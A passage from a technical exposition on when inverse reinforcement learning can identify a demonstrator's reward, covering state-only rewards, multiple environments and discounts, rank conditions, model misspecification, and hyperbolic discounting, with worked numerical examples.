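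A reward that depends only on the state is a much stronger assumption. The formula A*(s,a) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] must then give the same number for every action in s, which means

A*(s,a) − A*(s,b) = γ(E[V(s')|s,a] − E[V(s')|s,b]) for all actions a and b.

These equations are linear in V, and the observer knows every other term. If V is a solution, the full set of solutions is V + W, where W is any function whose expected next value in each state is the same under every action. If there are no terminal states, every constant function has this property.

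As noted earlier, no state-only reward fits the original example, so the observer can sometimes refute the assumption that reward depends only on state, unlike the assumption that it depends on state and action. In a modified example, one action at R ends the episode and the other leads to L, while one action at L ends the episode and the other returns to Start. Terminal states have value zero, so the observer can infer V(L) from the choice at R, V(Start) from the choice at L, and then V(R) from the choice at Start. Under the state-only assumption, one demonstrator in this one environment would therefore be enough to determine the whole reward.

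The differences between advantages on the left-hand side equal (1/β) times a difference of log-probabilities for a soft-optimal demonstrator too. Both models therefore give the same V for the same behaviour, and a state-only reward exists under one model exactly when it exists under the other. The inferred rewards differ by D(s). If the demonstrator in the modified example chose each action half the time in every state, V would be zero everywhere under both models. Every state's reward would be 0 under the hard-maximum model and −0.693 under the soft one, because with a reward of 0 a soft-optimal agent would prefer to prolong the episode and collect more entropy bonuses.

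Skalse and Abate mention a more extreme restriction to rewards that are non-zero on a single transition. No two of these rewards differ by shaping, so changing the discount is no longer necessarily harmful. But any restriction works only if the true reward and every reward the algorithm returns satisfy it.

### A second environment or discount

Data from a second demonstrator with the same reward can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the reward depends on state and action, and that the observer knows β for both demonstrators. Write P₁V for the table of expected next values in the first environment and P₂V for the same table in the second. Each demonstrator's behaviour gives a formula for the one reward they share, so the two formulas must agree:

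A₁ + V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = A₂ + V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂.

The observer can compute the advantages A₁ and A₂ from the two policies and solve for V₁ and V₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns.

For soft-optimal demonstrators, Cao and colleagues proved that the common reward "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant" when the environments differ enough, meaning that the equation V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂ has only solutions in which V₁ or V₂ is constant. This condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent test. The matrix with blocks I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side must have rank 2n − 1. The rank is one less than 2n because the constant cannot be recovered without terminal states.

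Neither paper covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, but their conditions carry over. In the soft-optimal case, (1/β) log π₁ and (1/β) log π₂ replace A₁ and A₂ in the equations above, and V₁ and V₂ are soft values. The unknowns are multiplied by the same matrix in both cases, and whether a solution is unique depends only on that matrix. It contains the transitions and discounts and does not depend on the demonstrator model.

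When only the discount differs, the test becomes simpler. Let W₁ and W₂ be the differences between two solutions. Then

W₁(s) − W₂(s) = E[γ₁W₁(s') − γ₂W₂(s') | s,a] for every action a.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected next value of γ₁W₁ − γ₂W₂ must be the same under every action. If only constant functions have that property, W₁ and W₂ are constant too. The same condition is exactly what is needed to recover a state-only reward from one demonstrator, as Rolland and colleagues also point out.

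The two-branch example fails the condition, but observing a demonstrator with a new discount still narrows down the reward. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 goes left with probability 0.589, so "left" leads by 0.36. The earlier formula for the lead at a new discount then gives V(L) − V(R) = 0.4, which implies that the two moves from Start have equal rewards. The observer now knows four of the six dimensions of the expected reward. No further discount would determine the other two, because every episode visits Start once and then either L or R once. Adding one number to both rewards at Start, or another to all four rewards at L and R, therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

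A deadline can make the reward identifiable, as a second discount can. Cao and colleagues study agents with a fixed number of steps left whose reward doesn't change over time. With one step left at Start, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose "left" and "right" equally often, since neither move gives any reward. With two steps left it would go left 55% of the time, so its preference comes entirely from what follows the move. They show that in environments with predictable transitions, if the agent can stay in its initial state and can reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Their proof is for soft-optimal agents, but the unknown values again enter in the same way for Boltzmann-rational ones.

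If the reward may depend on the next state, two environments with different transitions share R but not its averages over next states, so the equation for the common reward no longer holds. The second environment can still help identify R. If the demonstrator also acts in an environment where x leads to T1 with probability 0.6, it chooses x 55% of the time at L, because x is worth 0.2 more than y. Only payoffs that differ by 2 fit its choices in both environments, which rules out −10 and 14. An action with many possible next states would need many such environments.

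Skalse and colleagues also consider data in which a person compares short pieces of behaviour, including single transitions, and chooses between them with softmax probabilities. At β = 1, such a person would choose the outcome worth 3 over the one worth 1 about 88% of the time. Unlimited comparisons would reveal every reward except those of impossible transitions, but the observer has to ask questions instead of only watching.

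### How often the conditions hold

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix reached the required rank of 35 in all of them. The rank condition also held in a gridworld with 100 squares, both when moves went wrong 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other, and when only the discount varied. These simulations used soft-optimal experts, but the rank depends only on the environments, so the same environments would identify the reward of Boltzmann-rational demonstrators.

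Environments often contain things the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such environments, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward, even up to a constant. For example, a demonstrator might love sunshine, but its actions don't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny days adds the same amount to the return of every policy.

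But if no policy can affect the bonus, getting it wrong does no harm in a new environment where actions still don't affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the milder question of whether every reward that fits the first two demonstrators gives the right policy in a third environment. This is true exactly when a demonstrator in the third environment would add no information, which they express as another rank condition that also involves only transitions and discounts. In a gridworld with wind, they needed four experts with different wind patterns before the rewards transferred to any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, yet the inferred rewards transferred to a market with far more volatile productivity.

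Assuming that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, investment and the value of existing capital) also identified the reward exactly. The restriction is strong, but a reward with three weights is far easier to interpret than one with 8,000 separate entries.

Even when a rank condition holds, an observer who only has estimates can recover values with large errors. In the two-branch example, the observer finds V(L) − V(R) by dividing the change in the lead of "left" by the change in the discount. With 100 visits to Start by each demonstrator and discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, the standard error is about 0.7, larger than the true value of 0.4. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.51, it rises to about 28. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest, which measures how much the equations amplify errors. Rolland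 and colleagues give a threshold on the second smallest singular value that, when met with estimated transitions, guarantees the rank condition for the true ones.

### When no single reward fits

The equations for two demonstrators can also have no solution. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives a rank test for this when the experts are soft-optimal and have different discounts. It also shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discounts, the rewards that fit may not include the true one. In the example, an observer who believed that the second discount was 0.7 instead of 0.9 would calculate V(L) − V(R) = 0.8 and infer that the reward for "left" is 0.2 lower than the reward for "right", when both are zero. The observer could not detect the mistake from the data, because the wrong reward fits both policies perfectly.

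Whether a solution exists can depend on whether we use the Boltzmann-rational or the soft-optimal model. Suppose that in a second environment, y at R still has a reward of −1.4 but leads to L instead of ending the episode. Its optimal Q-value is −1.4 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.4, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes x at R with probability 0.881 instead of 0.953. The best action at R is still x, with a value of 1.6, so the demonstrator still goes left at Start 55% of the time.

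An observer who assumes a hard maximum can explain both policies with the true reward, but one who assumes a soft maximum can't explain both with any reward. Action x at R has a fixed reward and still ends the episode, so under the soft model the fall in its probability from 0.953 to 0.881 means that the value of R has risen by log(0.953/0.881) ≈ 0.078. This should have raised the value of "right" at Start by 0.039, but the demonstrator's behaviour there is unchanged.

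Conversely, a soft-optimal demonstrator with the same reward would reduce its preference for "left" from 0.522 to 0.459, because the second option at R is now more attractive. A hard-maximum observer would infer from x at R that the value of R had not changed, and could not explain the shift at Start.

So a second environment can show which model is wrong, but here the observer would need about 21,000 visits to Start in each environment to distinguish a shift of 0.039 from no shift at two standard errors. The test also assumes that the demonstrators have the same reward and that the observer knows both values of β, since a change in the reward or β could also produce a mismatch.

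### Demonstrators who do not discount exponentially

All of the above assumes that the demonstrator multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. Hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, usually fits data from experiments on people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the Boltzmann-rational model to any pattern of discounting, including this one.

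Exponential discounting is the only kind under which preferences never change merely because time passes. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, for example, divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Consider an agent deciding whether to join a gym, where buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. At the outset, buying, exercising and enjoying is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising and enjoying is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

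An agent can respond to this in three ways. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership believing it will exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never buys. Each type has its own Q-function, and applying a softmax to each gives three versions of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. At β = 1, the naïve version buys with probability 0.731 and then exercises with probability 0.269.

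In problems that always end within a fixed number of steps, Skalse and Abate prove that the policies of the naïve and sophisticated versions determine the reward up to a new form of shaping. They define this shaping as a change in reward that lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). Each state still has one free number, but no formula like γΦ(s') − Φ(s) gives the change in reward, so the observer has to work it out backwards from the end of the episode.

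In the gym example, if the reward for enjoying the benefits falls by 1, the reward for exercising must rise by 1/2 to leave a naïve agent's choice at the gym unchanged. With exponential discounting, no other change would be needed. Here, the fall in benefits lowers the value of the original plan by 1/3, while the rise in the exercise reward adds only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because exercise is one step away. The plan therefore loses 1/12, and the reward for buying must rise by 1/12 to make up for it. If the benefits had been worth only 20, the agent would never have planned to exercise, and the reward for buying would not have to change. The permitted changes therefore depend on the starting reward, whereas for exponential discounting they are the same for every reward.

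The ambiguity is also more troublesome because a common reason to learn a hyperbolic person's reward is to help them act more consistently. Consider a second reward that gives 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. A naïve agent behaves exactly the same under both rewards. Under the first reward, the person wants to be fit but puts off the effort. Under the second, they like having a membership and dislike exercise. A planner that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would recommend buying and exercising under the first reward, and buying and going home under the second.

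Skalse and Abate show that this happens in almost any environment that always ends. If the planner gives the next step a different weight than the demonstrator does, every true reward has a compatible rival that leads the planner to different behaviour. Matching that weight isn't always enough to prevent this. With γ = 0.5, the planner gives the next step the same weight as the hyperbolic agent, but it goes home at once under the first reward and still buys under the second. Skalse and Abate leave open the exact set of compatible rewards for the resolute version of the agent, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed.
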